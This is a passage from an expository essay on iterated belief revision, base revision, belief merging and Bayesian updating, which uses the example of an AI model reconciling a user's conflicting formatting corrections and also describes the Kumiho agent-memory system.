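The loss can be much larger than one request for tables. Suppose a user asks for brevity in January and then makes forty more corrections, none of which conflicts with what the assistant believes at the time. If the user withdraws the request in June by saying "Not brief", natural revision leaves the assistant with the beliefs it would have had without the January request or the forty later corrections. Friedman and Halpern describe the general rule that a contradictory input cancels everything back to the last point at which it would have been consistent. Booth and Meyer quote Hans Rott's complaint that natural revision treats the second-to-last input "with utter disrespect".

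In a well-known example from Darwiche and Pearl, you see a strange animal that looks like a bird, and as it comes closer you see that it is red. An expert then tells you that it isn't a bird. Under natural revision you stop believing that it is red, even though its colour has nothing to do with whether it is a bird.

*Iterated Belief Revision, Revised* (Jin and Thielscher, 2006) explains why the four postulates don't prevent this. The postulates protect conditional beliefs that the agent already has but never require it to form new ones. An agent that sees that the animal is red should come to believe that it would be red even if it were not a bird. C3 would preserve that belief if the agent already held it, and C4 requires only that the agent not rule out red.

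Jin and Thielscher, and independently Booth and Meyer, proposed a stronger condition, which Jin and Thielscher call Independence:

If ¬p ∉ B(E * q), then p ∈ B(E * p * q).

Independence requires that if learning q alone would leave p possible, an agent that learns p just before q must still believe p afterwards. In terms of the ranking, if p is true in v and false in w, and v ≥ w before revision by p, then v > w after it. Revision by the request for tables must therefore rank the two long answers differently, which rules out natural revision. Independence implies both C3 and C4.

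Independence is weaker than Recalcitrance, the rule behind lexicographic revision. Recalcitrance keeps p whenever p and q are logically consistent. "Use tables" is consistent with "Not both", so Recalcitrance keeps the tables. Independence doesn't apply, because an assistant given only "Be brief" and "Not both" would have ruled tables out.

Forgetting can also be correct. In one of Liberatore's examples, a hunter believes that a bird is red because a postman reported a red bird in a thicket. When there turns out to be no bird, the hunter has no reason to keep believing it is red. Similarly, a user who wants short answers may ask for tables only because they save space. If the user then says "Not brief", the assistant should drop the tables as well. Independence preserves the request for tables whether or not it depends on brevity, because the logical form is the same.

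### Which request survives "Not both"

Restrained revision has a compact rule for two successive corrections. Say that p and q counteract each other if, starting from E, revising by either would make the agent reject the other. Booth and Meyer proved that:

- if p and q counteract, B(E * p * q) = B(E * q);
- otherwise, B(E * p * q) = B(E * (p ∧ q)).

An agent using restrained revision either combines two successive corrections or ignores the earlier one. For example, once the assistant has accepted "Be brief", the corrections "Use tables" and "Not both" counteract each other, because accepting tables would mean wanting both and accepting "Not both" would mean giving up tables. The assistant therefore ignores the earlier of the two, the request for tables. More generally, restrained revision preserves all of an agent's beliefs through any series of inputs, provided that each input on its own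 is consistent with those beliefs.

Booth and Meyer defend this with another example about a red animal. You clearly see that a creature is red but can't tell what it is. A local expert says that if it is red, it is a bird. It comes closer, and you see that it is not a bird. You should still believe that it is red and give up the expert's rule. Restrained revision gives this result, but lexicographic revision keeps the rule because it is newer, which leads you to believe that the creature is not red.

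The board report has much the same structure, with the page limit first, the figures rule second and the mention of the board third. If the assistant starts out believing only that the figures can't all fit on one page, natural and restrained revision keep the page limit and leave out figures. Lexicographic revision produces the long report with all the figures, which is probably what the user wants. The page limit came first, as the sight of the red creature did, but the figures rule was written with board reports in mind, while the expert's rule was a careless generalisation. That difference is in what the sentences mean, and it has no effect on any of the three operators.

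### Ranking functions

Wolfgang Spohn's ranking functions replace the bare order with numbers. A function κ gives each world a rank, with 0 for the most plausible worlds and higher numbers for less plausible ones. The rank of a sentence, κ(p), is the lowest rank of any world where it is true. An agent believes p with firmness m if κ(p) = 0 and κ(¬p) = m, where m is at least 1.

To accept p with firmness m, the agent shifts the two groups of worlds as blocks:

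- where p is true, the new rank is κ(w) − κ(p);
- where p is false, the new rank is κ(w) − κ(¬p) + m.

Subtracting κ(p) brings the best p-worlds to rank 0, and the other line puts the best remaining worlds at rank m. Differences in rank within each group stay the same, as C1 and C2 require.

Suppose an assistant again starts with no opinion and hears "Be brief" and "Use tables". The result of "Not both" depends on how firmly it accepted each request:

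| Firmness of b | Firmness of t | Rank of bt | Rank of b¬t | Rank of ¬bt | Rank of ¬b¬t | After "Not both" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | Brief, no tables |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 | Tables, not brief |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | One or the other |

The first row gives the same order as restrained revision, and the second gives the same order as lexicographic revision. The dispute over which to use is thus partly about how firmly to hold the newest correction. Darwiche and Pearl's own operator produces the last row, since it gives every newly accepted sentence a firmness of 1.

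Degrees of firmness are difficult to assign. Users rarely say how firm a request is, and Friedman and Halpern find no choice of degree well motivated, including the fixed value of 1.

A user who says "Be brief", "Use tables" and "Use tables" again has probably shown that tables matter, so repetition is one possible guide to which request to keep. Under natural and restrained revision, though, the repeat changes nothing in this example, because the worlds it might have separated are already in order, and "Not both" still removes the tables. Spohn's rule can even make a repeated request weaker. If the assistant holds a request with firmness 3 and accepts it again with firmness 1, its firmness drops to 1.

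Jin and Thielscher changed the rule so that firmness accumulates. Their version, reinforcement revision, adds m to the rank of every world where p is false. With m = 1 throughout, the second "Use tables" raises b¬t from rank 1 to rank 2 and leaves ¬bt at 1, so after "Not both" the assistant keeps the tables. They recommend adding degrees when the same information comes from independent sources. A user who repeats a request is not a second independent source, but may be repeating it because the assistant ignored it the first time.

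### Improvement operators

*Improvement Operators* (Konieczny and Pino Pérez, 2008) presents a gradual method that needs no numbers from the user. The method drops the Success postulate, so the agent doesn't have to believe a new sentence immediately. Each time the agent receives a sentence p, it moves the worlds where p is true up one level of plausibility relative to the others. If it receives p often enough, it comes to believe p.

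The ranking conditions include C1, C2, Independence and a limit on how far p-worlds can rise. If a world where p is false was one level above a p-world, the two now tie, and if it was further above, it stays ahead. Together, the conditions completely determine the new ranking, so there is only one improvement operator for a given initial ranking.

For the same user, it works like this:

| Correction | Ranking |
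|---|---|
| None yet | bt = b¬t = ¬bt = ¬b¬t |
| "Be brief" | bt = b¬t > ¬bt = ¬b¬t |
| "Use tables" | bt > b¬t = ¬bt > ¬b¬t |
| "Not brief" | bt = ¬bt > b¬t = ¬b¬t |
| "Not brief" again | ¬bt > bt = ¬b¬t > b¬t |

The request for tables remains in effect throughout. The first "Not brief" only cancels the earlier request for brevity, leaving the assistant with no preference about length, and the second makes it prefer long answers. A user who has plainly said "Not brief" would find it annoying to have to repeat it. The method makes more sense for weak evidence, such as a user shortening one draft, which may not reflect a lasting preference.

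Other researchers have since taken up the idea. Schwind and colleagues (2026) treat improvement operators as a more general class than the standard operators for iterated revision. Schwind and others had earlier used improvement operators to train classifiers, and Aravanis reports that these performed competitively with standard machine-learning methods. Aravanis's own study instead models the training of a simple kind of neural network as a series of lexicographic revisions.

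### Friedman and Halpern's critique

The examples so far favor different methods. Natural revision gives the wrong answer about the red animal and the right one about the bird in the thicket. Restrained revision gets the red animal right, but in the board report it drops the rule the user wrote for the occasion. Friedman and Halpern argue that such conflicts are to be expected when researchers propose postulates, justify each in a sentence of English and prove a theorem about them. They say nobody can tell whether a postulate is reasonable without an ontology, their term for an account of what the agent's state represents and what its observations are.

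They describe two settings. In the first, the agent knows that its observations are true. It can then never observe p and later ¬p, so C2 never applies, and observing p and then q always has the same effect as observing both together. In the second, the agent weighs each observation against its existing beliefs. A scientist who believes that heavy objects fall faster may drop a heavy textbook and a light novel from the tower of Pisa, see them land together, and still not change her mind after one trial, which violates even the Success postulate.

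Users' corrections don't fit either account neatly. Users contradict themselves, so their corrections can't all be lasting truths about what they want, but each correction deserves more weight than a single experiment.

It isn't clear what counts as a single correction. Suppose a user with no earlier requests says "Be brief and use tables" and then "Not brief". If the assistant treats the first message as one sentence, b ∧ t, then "Not brief" contradicts it, and every operator that satisfies C2 makes the assistant forget the tables too. If the assistant splits the message into two requests, lexicographic and restrained revision keep the tables. Jin and Thielscher discuss an earlier version of this objection, in which someone learns that an adder and a multiplier in a circuit both work and then learns that the adder doesn't. They reply that the operators designed to avoid the problem bring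 in a whole ranking with each input, and so revise by more than a sentence. This defends C2 but doesn't settle how to divide a user's message into requests.

Defenders of the postulates can reply that the ranking conditions already supply part of an ontology. If a correction concerns only whether p, it gives the agent a reason to change how p-worlds compare with the others, but no reason to reorder worlds that agree about p. Spohn makes this argument, and Jin and Thielscher use it to defend C2. The postulates then apply when a correction concerns only whether p, which a designer can check. "Not brief" meets this condition if the user is talking only about length, but not if the user wanted tables only to save space, because then the message also bears on which long answers are better. This reply seems right, but it means the assistant has to interpret a correction before applying any postulate.

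Liberatore instead judges operators by the states they can reach. Lexicographic revision can build any ranking starting from no opinion at all, which suits a new user. But it can never make two worlds tie once it has separated them, so an assistant that asks the user whenever its best options tie will ask less and less. No revision operator can return an assistant to having no opinion about anything, because every revision adds a belief, so "Forget everything I've told you" requires some other operation. These properties hold whatever the sentences mean, but whether an assistant needs a particular ability depends on its job.

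All these methods must also store the ranking, and twenty yes-or-no features of an answer give more than a million worlds to rank. Lexicographic revision has an equivalent method that stores only the corrections, in the order they arrived. Jin and Thielscher attribute this method to Konieczny and Pino Pérez. To compare two worlds, the assistant finds the most recent correction on which they differ and prefers the world that satisfies it.

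## Keeping the list of corrections and ranking them by authority

An assistant that keeps its corrections as a list can work out their consequences again for each task, so removing a correction also removes the conclusions that depended on it. A list is also easier to check and compute with than a ranking of possible worlds. *Base Revision Operations and Schemes* (Nebel, 1994) assigns priorities only to the sentences used to represent the agent's beliefs, because ranking every sentence the agent accepts is unrealistic.

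### Two lists with the same consequences

People with identical belief sets can have different belief bases. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Abe and Bob both believe that the Liberal Party will support a steel subsidy (p) and that Ms Smith, a Liberal MP, will vote for it (q). Abe holds p and q as separate beliefs. Bob holds p and p ↔ q, "Ms Smith will vote for it if and only if the party supports it". The two lists have the same logical consequences. When both men learn that the party will not support the subsidy, Abe still believes that Ms Smith will vote for it, but Bob concludes that she won't.

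Ana and Ben, who wanted different things in long answers, differ in the same way. Ana's list contains t, "the answer uses tables", and Ben's contains b ↔ t, "the answer uses tables if and only if it is brief". Both add b and later replace it with ¬b. Ana's long answers then have tables and Ben's do not, as each wanted. The lists produce this result from the users' own words alone, whereas a theory of belief sets can do so only by giving each user a different ranking or selection function.

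A list also avoids the problem with Recovery. In the cover example, the assistant deletes the entries for the logo and the date, so a later request for at least one of them does not restore either entry.

Some designers think that storing what the user said is not enough. In an example from *HabitusMem* (2026), a user has repeatedly rejected Penfolds wine and now asks for a bottle without naming a brand. With only a record of past orders, the agent has to work out what the user would like. HabitusMem instead stores conclusions, such as a preference for mid-priced reds, each with its evidence, scope and status. This helps with preferences the user never stated. However, a stored conclusion may outlast the evidence for it, so the system has to recheck its conclusions when the evidence changes, which a list of the user's own statements does not require.

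### Finding the corrections that conflict

To stop believing something, the assistant has to find the entries that imply it. A kernel for p is a set of entries that together imply p, but no longer do if any one of them is removed. The board example has one kernel for ¬d, "the report is not for the board", which consists of the page limit b, the figures rule d → f and the fixed fact h.

A further correction makes the example more interesting. Suppose the user has also said that reports should leave out salaries (s). A report with all the figures would include the salaries, so there is another fixed fact, k, which is f → ¬s. The list now has two kernels for ¬d:

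- b, d → f and h
- s, d → f and k

An incision function chooses at least one entry from every kernel, and kernel contraction deletes the chosen entries. If h and k must stay, the assistant can delete either the figures rule, which is in both kernels, or both the page limit and the salary rule.

An incision function may also choose b from one kernel and d → f from the other. This removes b unnecessarily, because deleting d → f alone is enough. One postulate allows this and another rules it out. Let A be the list and A ÷ p be what remains after removing p.

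- **Relevance:** if q is in A but not in A ÷ p, then there is a set A′ that contains A ÷ p, is part of A and does not imply p, although A′ ∪ {q} does.
- **Core-retainment:** the same, except that A′ can be any part of A.

Removing b along with d → f satisfies Core-retainment, since b helps imply ¬d together with d → f and h. But it violates Relevance, because the remaining list includes s and k, so restoring d → f would imply ¬d even without b.

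Partial meet contraction, which keeps what the best remainders have in common, works on lists as well as on belief sets. On lists it always satisfies Relevance, so every partial meet contraction is a kernel contraction, but not the other way round. Ribeiro (2024), in *Semantic Constructions for Belief Base Contraction*, describes both kinds of contraction in terms of possible worlds. "Smooth" kernel contraction is associated with core-retainment and a condition called relative closure. Relevance is the better requirement for an assistant, because if the assistant drops a user's page-limit correction for no reason, the user will have to repeat it.

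Unlike belief sets, lists can also remain useful when they are inconsistent, because two inconsistent lists can still differ. Consolidation repairs such a list by removing enough entries to make it consistent. It is contraction by a contradiction, and logicians write the result as A!.

The assistant therefore has a choice about when to resolve a conflict. Internal revision makes room for the new sentence and then adds it. External revision adds the sentence first and then removes whatever implies its negation:

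- internal: (A ÷ ¬p) ∪ {p}
- external: (A ∪ {p}) ÷ ¬p

External revision suits an assistant that saves each correction at once and resolves conflicts later. External and internal revision both accept the new sentence, but neither is a special case of the other. If the assistant adds d to the original list of b, d → f and h, the kernel for ¬d still consists of those three entries, so external revision keeps d. If the assistant consolidates the list instead, it must remove an entry from the contradiction's kernel, which includes d, so it may remove d. Adding a sentence and then consolidating is called semi-revision, and it does not satisfy the Success postulate.

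### Sorting the list

Kernels show which corrections conflict but not which to keep. A prioritised base settles that by sorting the corrections into ranked classes. The assistant starts with the highest class, keeps as much of it as it can without contradiction, and then does the same with each lower class in turn.

In the original board example, the highest class contains h and d, because h is a fact about page sizes and the user has just said that the report is for the board. Suppose the figures rule comes next and the page limit last. The assistant keeps h and d, then adds d → f, which is consistent with them and together with d implies f. It cannot add b, because f and h imply ¬b, so it writes a long report with all the figures. Dalal's method, which counts changed letters, gave the opposite answer.

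The procedure does not require the assistant to delete the page limit. If the assistant keeps the whole list and reruns the procedure for the next report, which is not for the board, all the entries are consistent and the page limit applies. The assistant has therefore treated the board report as an exception without anyone having to write ¬d → b.

Delgrande, Dubois and Lang (2006), in *Iterated revision as prioritized merging*, compare several ways of choosing within a class. The differences show up when the page limit, the salary rule and the figures rule all have the same priority and a request for British spelling ranks below them:

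| Method | Rule | What remains for a board report |
|---|---|---|
| Best-out | Accept whole classes from the top and stop before the first that causes a contradiction | None of the four corrections |
| Discrimin | In each class, keep any selection to which nothing can be added; believe what all such selections imply | British spelling, and either the figures rule or the other two |
| Leximin | Keep only the selections with the most entries | British spelling, the page limit and the salary rule |

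Best-out drops the spelling request, even though it has nothing to do with the conflict. Leximin drops the figures rule only because it conflicts with two other corrections. Discrimin leaves the choice open, which is a good reason to ask the user.

Priorities can come from authority, scope or date, and lawyers have a maxim for each: a higher authority prevails over a lower one, a specific rule over a general one, and a later rule over an earlier one. In the board example, the figures rule is both more specific and newer than the page limit, so it takes priority by both scope and date. If the user had stated the figures rule first, it would take priority by scope but the page limit would take priority by date, and the assistant would need to know which criterion matters more.

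Even a sensible ranking can discard too much. Suppose the employer forbids salaries in reports, so the salary rule ranks first, then the figures rule, then the page limit. The salary rule conflicts with "all the figures", so the assistant drops the figures rule completely, though the user would surely have wanted all the other figures. A list keeps or drops each entry whole, so smaller entries work better, such as one for sales figures and another for costs.

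The result thus depends on how the assistant divides the user's words into entries, as it did with "Be brief and use tables". Critics such as Dalal object that such distinctions are arbitrary. Nebel (1992) reports the reply that working from a list amounts to treating its sentences as more relevant than those that merely follow from them. Revisions of prioritised lists are exactly those that come from ordering sentences by relevance in this way. However, Nebel (1991) found that these revisions do not satisfy all the rationality postulates.

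### Iterated revision as a special case

Delgrande and his co-authors noticed that iterated revision is prioritised merging with one sentence in each class and the newest sentence in the highest class. They then asked how many of the postulates for iterated revision follow from simple conditions on priorities. For example, the result must be consistent, the agent must accept all the sentences if they are consistent with one another, and a lower class must never make the agent give up something it accepted from higher classes.

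These conditions imply C3, C4, Independence and Recalcitrance. So if the last few corrections are consistent with one another, the agent has to accept them all. Natural and restrained revision violate this requirement. After "Be brief", "Use tables" and "Not both", an agent using either method drops the tables, although the last two corrections are compatible. C1 also follows if the agent can merge the higher classes first and then treat the result as a single sentence.

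C2, under which a contradictory correction completely cancels the previous one, does not follow from the other conditions. Adding it to them leaves exactly one method, linear merging, which goes through the corrections from newest to oldest and keeps each one that is consistent with those already kept. For an assistant that started with no opinion, linear merging gives the same beliefs as lexicographic revision.

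This result narrows the choice considerably, but only for someone who accepts strict priorities, under which repeating a low-priority request ten times has no more effect than making it once. Delgrande and colleagues mention a softer kind of priority, under which enough repetitions could outweigh a higher-ranking sentence, but leave it for later work.

### Corrections the assistant may refuse

Most of the operators described so far always accept the sentence that triggers a revision. Several others can reject it, though people disagree about whether an assistant should ever refuse a correction from its own user.

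In Makinson's screened revision (1997), the agent never removes the core beliefs it currently holds, and it accepts a new sentence only if it is consistent with them. If the employer's salary rule is in the core, the assistant refuses to put salaries in a report. It accepts "this one's for the board", which is consistent with the core, and then has to give up the figures rule.

Credibility-limited revision starts from a set of credible sentences. The agent revises by a credible sentence as usual and ignores any other. In terms of possible worlds, the agent ranks only some of them, including all those it currently thinks possible, and accepts a sentence if at least one ranked world makes it true. *On Limited Non-Prioritised Belief Revision Operators with Dynamic Scope* (2021) sets out the postulates. Relative success replaces the Success postulate and requires that the agent either accept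 the sentence or change nothing. Another postulate requires that an agent that accepts a sentence also accept any weaker one.

The agent may also use its ranking of worlds, instead of a separate list of credible sentences, to decide whether to accept a correction. *Interval Orders, Biorders and Credibility-limited Belief Revision* (2026) uses looser orderings of worlds, under which some sentences have no best world. The agent ignores such sentences, which keeps its beliefs consistent but violates Success.

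Refusing a correction outright is often too crude. *System of Spheres-based Two Level Credibility-limited Revisions* (2023) adds a middle level, at which the agent does not accept the new sentence but stops believing its negation. This would suit an assistant that finds "the page limit is off" in a forwarded email of uncertain origin. The assistant should no longer be sure that the limit applies, but it should not assume that the limit is gone, and it can ask which is true.

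Selective revision accepts part of a message. A function f turns the new sentence p into a sentence f(p), normally one that follows from p, and the agent revises by f(p). Given "Delete the old drafts and switch off the audit log", an assistant could accept only the part about the drafts. Shielded contraction is the counterpart for withdrawals, where the agent refuses to give up certain beliefs. All these operators require someone to decide beforehand what is core, credible or acceptable, and the postulates give little help with that.

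### Kumiho, a memory for agents

*Graph-Native Cognitive Memory for AI Agents* (Park, 2026) applies this theory to a working system, Kumiho, which stores an agent's memories as a graph. Park's company, Kumiho Inc., sells the graph server as a cloud service.

Each memory is an item with one or more versions, and no version changes after the agent creates it. Movable tags mark the current versions, and the agent's belief base is the content of the tagged versions. If a user who preferred warm colours now prefers cool ones, Kumiho creates a new version of the colour preference, links it to the old one with a "supersedes" edge and moves the tag. To withdraw a belief without replacing it, Kumiho removes the tags from every version that contains it and hides the item from ordinary searches.

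Other links record what depends on what. In Park's example, the agent had chosen an earth-tone palette because the user liked warm colours. When that preference changes, Kumiho can follow the links from it to the palette. Kumiho does not alter the palette, but the agent can then reconsider it.

Park claims to prove that Kumiho satisfies the AGM postulates from Success to Extensionality, which the paper numbers K\*2 to K\*6, as well as Relevance and Core-retainment. Park deliberately rejects Recovery. If a version contains three beliefs and the agent withdraws one, the agent loses all three, and adding that one back does not restore the other two. A user who says "ignore my last message" can still get everything back, because the agent can move the tag to the earlier version. Undoing a correction is therefore a separate operation from making a similar one later.

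The same example reveals a gap in the proofs. The Relevance and Core-retainment postulates allow the agent to lose a belief only if that belief helps to imply the one being withdrawn. If one version contains both "be brief" and "use British spelling", withdrawing brevity also removes the spelling request, which violates both postulates because the spelling request does not help to imply brevity. Park concedes in the proof that adding the other belief back would not restore the withdrawn one, but treats being stored together as enough of a connection, although this does not satisfy the postulates. Both postulates do hold if each version contains a single belief, which Kumiho allows but does not require.

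The logic is also very weak. The belief base contains only triples, each with an item, a property and a value, such as "favourite colour, summary, blue". Any two different triples are logically independent, so "blue" and "black" do not contradict each other. Kumiho replaces the old colour only because both colours are versions of the same item. This independence makes consistency easy to prove, but it also means Kumiho cannot detect the conflict in the board report. The page limit and the figures rule would be separate items, and neither contains the sentence ¬d that they jointly imply. If the agent tried to withdraw ¬d, Kumiho would find nothing to remove. Park deliberately left out such joint consequences to keep the system fast.

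Park tested the software on 49 scenarios covering all seven postulates, and it passed them all. The scenarios included ten rapid changes to one item and items with similar names, such as "color" and "colour". This is good evidence that the software performs its basic operations as intended, but, as Park acknowledges, it does not show that an agent using the software behaves better. In one real case, a user's favourite colour changed from blue to black. A later search returned both and ranked blue higher (4.70 against 3.27). The system relied on an instruction telling the agent to prefer the newer memory.

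It remains open whether Kumiho satisfies Superexpansion and Subexpansion (K\*7 and K\*8). To prove that it does, Park would have to show that Kumiho's choices follow a single ordering of the agent's beliefs. Park considers ordering them by date, by how many other memories depend on them or by a confidence score, and suspects that different kinds of belief need different orderings. For instance, the newest statement of a preference should probably take priority, whereas the ranking of a fact should depend on the evidence for it.

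### The cost of exact revision

Almeida and Casals call exact AGM revision infeasible for large applications because of its worst-case complexity. The hard part is checking consistency. To decide whether a correction can stay, the assistant must determine whether any possible world satisfies both it and everything already kept.

With strict priorities, each class contains one correction, so linear merging needs at most one consistency check per correction. Ties require more computation. Ten separate pairs of conflicting corrections in the same class allow 2¹⁰ = 1,024 different selections, and the number of kernels can grow just as fast.

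Kumiho avoids nearly all of this computation because it never works out what several memories imply together. It replaces a belief in a fixed number of steps and withdraws one by scanning the current tags, usually fewer than a hundred.

One user's few dozen corrections should rarely come near the worst case, so an assistant could probably run exact checks. Translating the corrections into logic may be harder. In Kumiho, the language model chooses the words in each triple, so two requests that mean the same thing can become different triples. The two requests can then lead to different revisions, even though extensionality holds for the triples.

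## Treating corrections as votes or as evidence about what the user wants

Suppose a user asks for brief answers on Monday and Tuesday, then asks for tables on Wednesday, and the two requests conflict. An assistant that ranks corrections by date follows only Wednesday's request, even though asking for brevity twice may mean that it matters more to the user. Two approaches take repetition into account by giving no single correction automatic priority. One treats corrections as votes and looks for the answer that best fits them as a group. The other treats them as evidence about a preference the assistant cannot observe, and infers the most probable preference from everything the user has said.

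### Merging under constraints

Belief merging combines several sources of sentences into one consistent result. *Logic Based Merging* (Konieczny and Pino Pérez, 2011) sets out the usual framework. It starts from a profile E, which lists the sources and counts repeats separately, and an integrity constraint μ, a sentence that the result must satisfy. The merged result is written Δμ(E). For an assistant, each correction can be a source, and μ can hold fixed facts, such as how much fits on a page.

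The framework has nine postulates, IC0 to IC8. Six of them, IC0 to IC3, IC7 and IC8, are close counterparts of the AGM postulates, with μ in place of the new correction. The other three cover how to treat the sources, as does an optional majority postulate. The profile E₁ + E₂ contains all the sources in E₁ and all those in E₂.

| Postulate | Condition | What it demands of an assistant |
|---|---|---|
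| IC4 | If K₁ and K₂ each imply μ, then Δμ(K₁ + K₂) is consistent with K₁ exactly when it is consistent with K₂ | Don't favour either of two corrections |
| IC5 | Δμ(E₁) ∧ Δμ(E₂) implies Δμ(E₁ + E₂) | If an answer is among the best for two groups of corrections, it is among the best for both together |
| IC6 | If Δμ(E₁) ∧ Δμ(E₂) is consistent, then Δμ(E₁ + E₂) implies it | If such answers exist, choose only from them |
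| Majority | For some n, merging E₁ with n copies of E₂ gives a result that implies Δμ(E₂) | Let any group of corrections prevail if the user repeats it often enough |

IC4 rules out preferring the newest correction. If one message asks for a brief answer without tables and the next asks for a long answer with tables, the merged result must be consistent with each request or with neither.

Revision is a special case of merging. Konieczny and Pino Pérez report that when the profile has only one source, K, merging it under the constraint μ is an AGM revision of K by μ. A designer can therefore choose revision by putting the newest correction in μ, where it always prevails, or merging by putting it in the profile, where it is one vote among several.

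### Two requests for brevity and one for tables

The best-known merging rules measure how far each possible world is from each source. As in Dalal's method, the distance is the number of letters that would have to change to satisfy the source. With b for a brief answer and t for one that uses tables, as before, the constraint is ¬(b ∧ t), which leaves three kinds of answer:

| Answer | Monday: b | Tuesday: b | Wednesday: t | Sum | Maximum |
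|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief, no tables | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Long, with tables | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Long, no tables | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |

The sum rule picks the answer with the smallest total, so it keeps brevity. Lexicographic revision, which puts the newest correction first, keeps tables.

The maximum rule picks the answer whose largest distance is smallest, to avoid leaving any source badly dissatisfied. Here all three answers tie, even the one that satisfies none of the requests. This violates IC6, since the brief answer is the only one that is best both for the first request for brevity and for the other two requests taken together. A refinement called leximax fixes this by sorting each answer's distances from largest to smallest and comparing the lists entry by entry. The brief answer's list is 1, 0, 0, which beats 1, 1, 0 and 1, 1, 1, so leximax also keeps brevity.

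The sum and leximax rules always agree when every distance is 0 or 1, but they can differ otherwise, as in an example from Konieczny and Pino Pérez. Four co-owners of a block of flats are deciding whether to build a swimming pool, a tennis court and a car park, and building two or more will raise the rent. Two owners want all three and don't mind the rent. The third wants nothing built and no rent increase, and the fourth wants the court and the car park without an increase. The sum rule's result is to build all three and raise the rent, which is at distances of 0, 0, 4 and 1 from the four owners' wishes. Leximax's result is to build either the court or the car park and leave the rent alone, at distances of 2, 2, 1 and 1.

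Rules like leximax, known as arbitration rules, make most sense when the sources are people. The owner who wanted nothing built deserves consideration in a way that an old message from a single user does not. An assistant shared by a team might have good reason to use leximax, but the sum rule is easier to defend for one user.

Leximax also produced a plan that none of the owners had proposed. Konieczny and Pino Pérez point out that such a compromise is sometimes wrong. If several doctors recommend different treatments, choosing one is better than blending them. Requests about format can be similar, since a medium-length answer with a partial table may suit nobody.

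To count votes, the assistant must track who said what and how often. If it pools everything into one set, the two requests for brevity become a single entry and count no more than the one opposing request. Konieczny and Pino Pérez make the same objection to methods that pool the sources first and then look for consistent subsets.

The count can also be misleading because users tend to repeat requests that an assistant ignores, so the totals partly reflect how poorly the assistant followed each request.

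### Doyle's impossibility theorem

Votes are only one possible way to choose between conflicting corrections. *Rational Belief Revision* (Doyle, 1991) lists several reasons for keeping one belief over another: it may be more specific, more probable, newer, held longer, or from a higher authority. The preferences for newer beliefs and for those held longer conflict. Each reason also ranks only some pairs of beliefs, since probabilities may be unknown, for example, and authorities do not address everything.

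Doyle argues that the reason for minimal change is economic. People keep old beliefs because they are useful and took effort to acquire, though logic alone does not require keeping them. Doyle therefore uses the economist's standard of rationality, on which an agent should choose the result it most prefers. If several results are equally good, the agent may pick any of them. AGM revision instead keeps only what the best results have in common, which may be worse than each of them.

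Doyle also objects to putting all beliefs in a single strict order. Suppose a list contains 1,001 sentences of nearly equal value, and the agent must give up either the highest-ranked one or all the others. Under a strict ranking, the agent keeps the top sentence and discards a thousand that are almost as good. Doyle suggests that weighing or voting would be more sensible, but a ranking of individual sentences cannot express either.

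The agent then needs a policy for combining partial criteria into one overall ranking of the possible results. Doyle lists five conditions that such a policy should meet:

- Collective rationality: the policy accepts any set of criteria, however incomplete, and produces a transitive ranking.
- The Pareto principle: if at least one criterion prefers X to Y and none prefers Y to X, the overall ranking prefers X.
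- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the overall order of X and Y depends only on how the criteria rank those two.
- Nondictatorship: no single criterion determines the overall ranking whatever the others prefer.
- Conflict resolution: if any criterion compares X and Y, so does the overall ranking.

Doyle and Michael Wellman proved that no policy meets all five conditions when there are more than two possible results. Their theorem adapts Kenneth Arrow's result about elections. In Arrow's version, the criteria are voters who each rank every pair of candidates, and the overall ranking must also cover every pair. Under those requirements, the first four conditions already conflict. Doyle and Wellman allow criteria to leave some pairs unranked, and their fifth condition, conflict resolution, replaces Arrow's requirement that the overall ranking be complete.

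Much of the difficulty comes from having to accept all possible criteria. Suppose recency ranks a brief answer above a table, specificity ranks a table above a chart, and authority ranks a chart above a brief answer, and none of them compares any other pair. No two criteria conflict, but the Pareto principle requires putting the brief answer above the table, the table above the chart, and the chart above the brief answer. This is a cycle, so no ranking can satisfy it. The first two conditions are therefore enough to produce the contradiction when there are three such criteria.

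Complete criteria cannot produce a cycle in this way, because unanimous preferences are then transitive. Arrow's theorem depends more on independence, which lets the policy use only the order of two options, not how far apart they are. The sum rule does use how far apart they are, because it adds up distances.

Doyle mentions restricting the kinds of criteria as one way to avoid the theorem's impossibility result. The twice-brevity example shows how this can work, because each correction in it only divides answers into those that obey it and those that don't. If all criteria have this form, the assistant can rank answers by how many criteria they satisfy. This method always gives a complete and transitive ranking, and it meets the Pareto, independence and nondictatorship conditions. The theorem therefore does not rule out combining corrections that each make a single yes-or-no request, but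 it still applies to criteria such as date and authority, which have more than two levels.

The other ways out give up one of the conditions:

- Without conflict resolution, some options remain incomparable. That is acceptable in an assistant that can ask the user.
- Without nondictatorship, the designer can put the criteria in a fixed order, so that the second decides only when the first has no preference. Doyle finds this inflexible and expects such orders to need continual revision by hand.
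- Without independence, the choice between brevity and tables could change just because a third option became available.

### Updating on noisy evidence

The second approach assumes that the user has a real preference and that each message is an imperfect sign of it. People phrase things badly, exaggerate, or ask for something that suits only the task in front of them. The assistant should combine these signs using Bayes' rule. For each message, it multiplies the probability of each possible preference by the probability of the message if the user had that preference, then rescales the results to add up to 1.

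Suppose the user cares more about either brevity or tables, and the assistant starts with even odds between them. It assumes that 80 per cent of requests match the real preference. Each request for brevity then multiplies the odds in favour of brevity by 0.8/0.2 = 4, and each request for tables divides them by 4. After two requests for brevity and one for tables, the odds are 4 × 4 ÷ 4 = 4 to 1, so the probability that the user cares more about brevity is 80 per cent.

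The logarithms of these factors add up, so each request counts as an equal vote and Bayes' rule gives the same result as the sum rule. Weighted sums of adapters combine changes to a model's weights on a similar principle. Bayes' rule can also count some requests more than others. If the assistant considers Wednesday's message 99 per cent reliable because it was so clear, the odds become 99 to 16 in favour of tables, a probability of about 86 per cent.

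This calculation assumes that the user's preference stays the same throughout. *HabitusMem* gives a version that allows for change:

new belief in z ∝ p(message | z) × Σ p(z | z′) × old belief in z′

Here z is the user's present preference, z′ is what it may have been before, and ∝ means "is proportional to". The paper uses an integral instead of a sum to cover continuous preferences. The assistant first allows for the chance that the preference has changed, then takes the new message into account.

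If the preference has a 20 per cent chance of switching between one message and the next, the same three requests make brevity only 41 per cent likely, so tables become the more likely preference. The result reverses at a switching rate of about 13.5 per cent. A Bayesian assistant can therefore follow either the majority of requests or the newest one, depending on how often it assumes users change their minds. It can learn very little about that rate from the three messages.

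### HabitusMem: conclusions written as text

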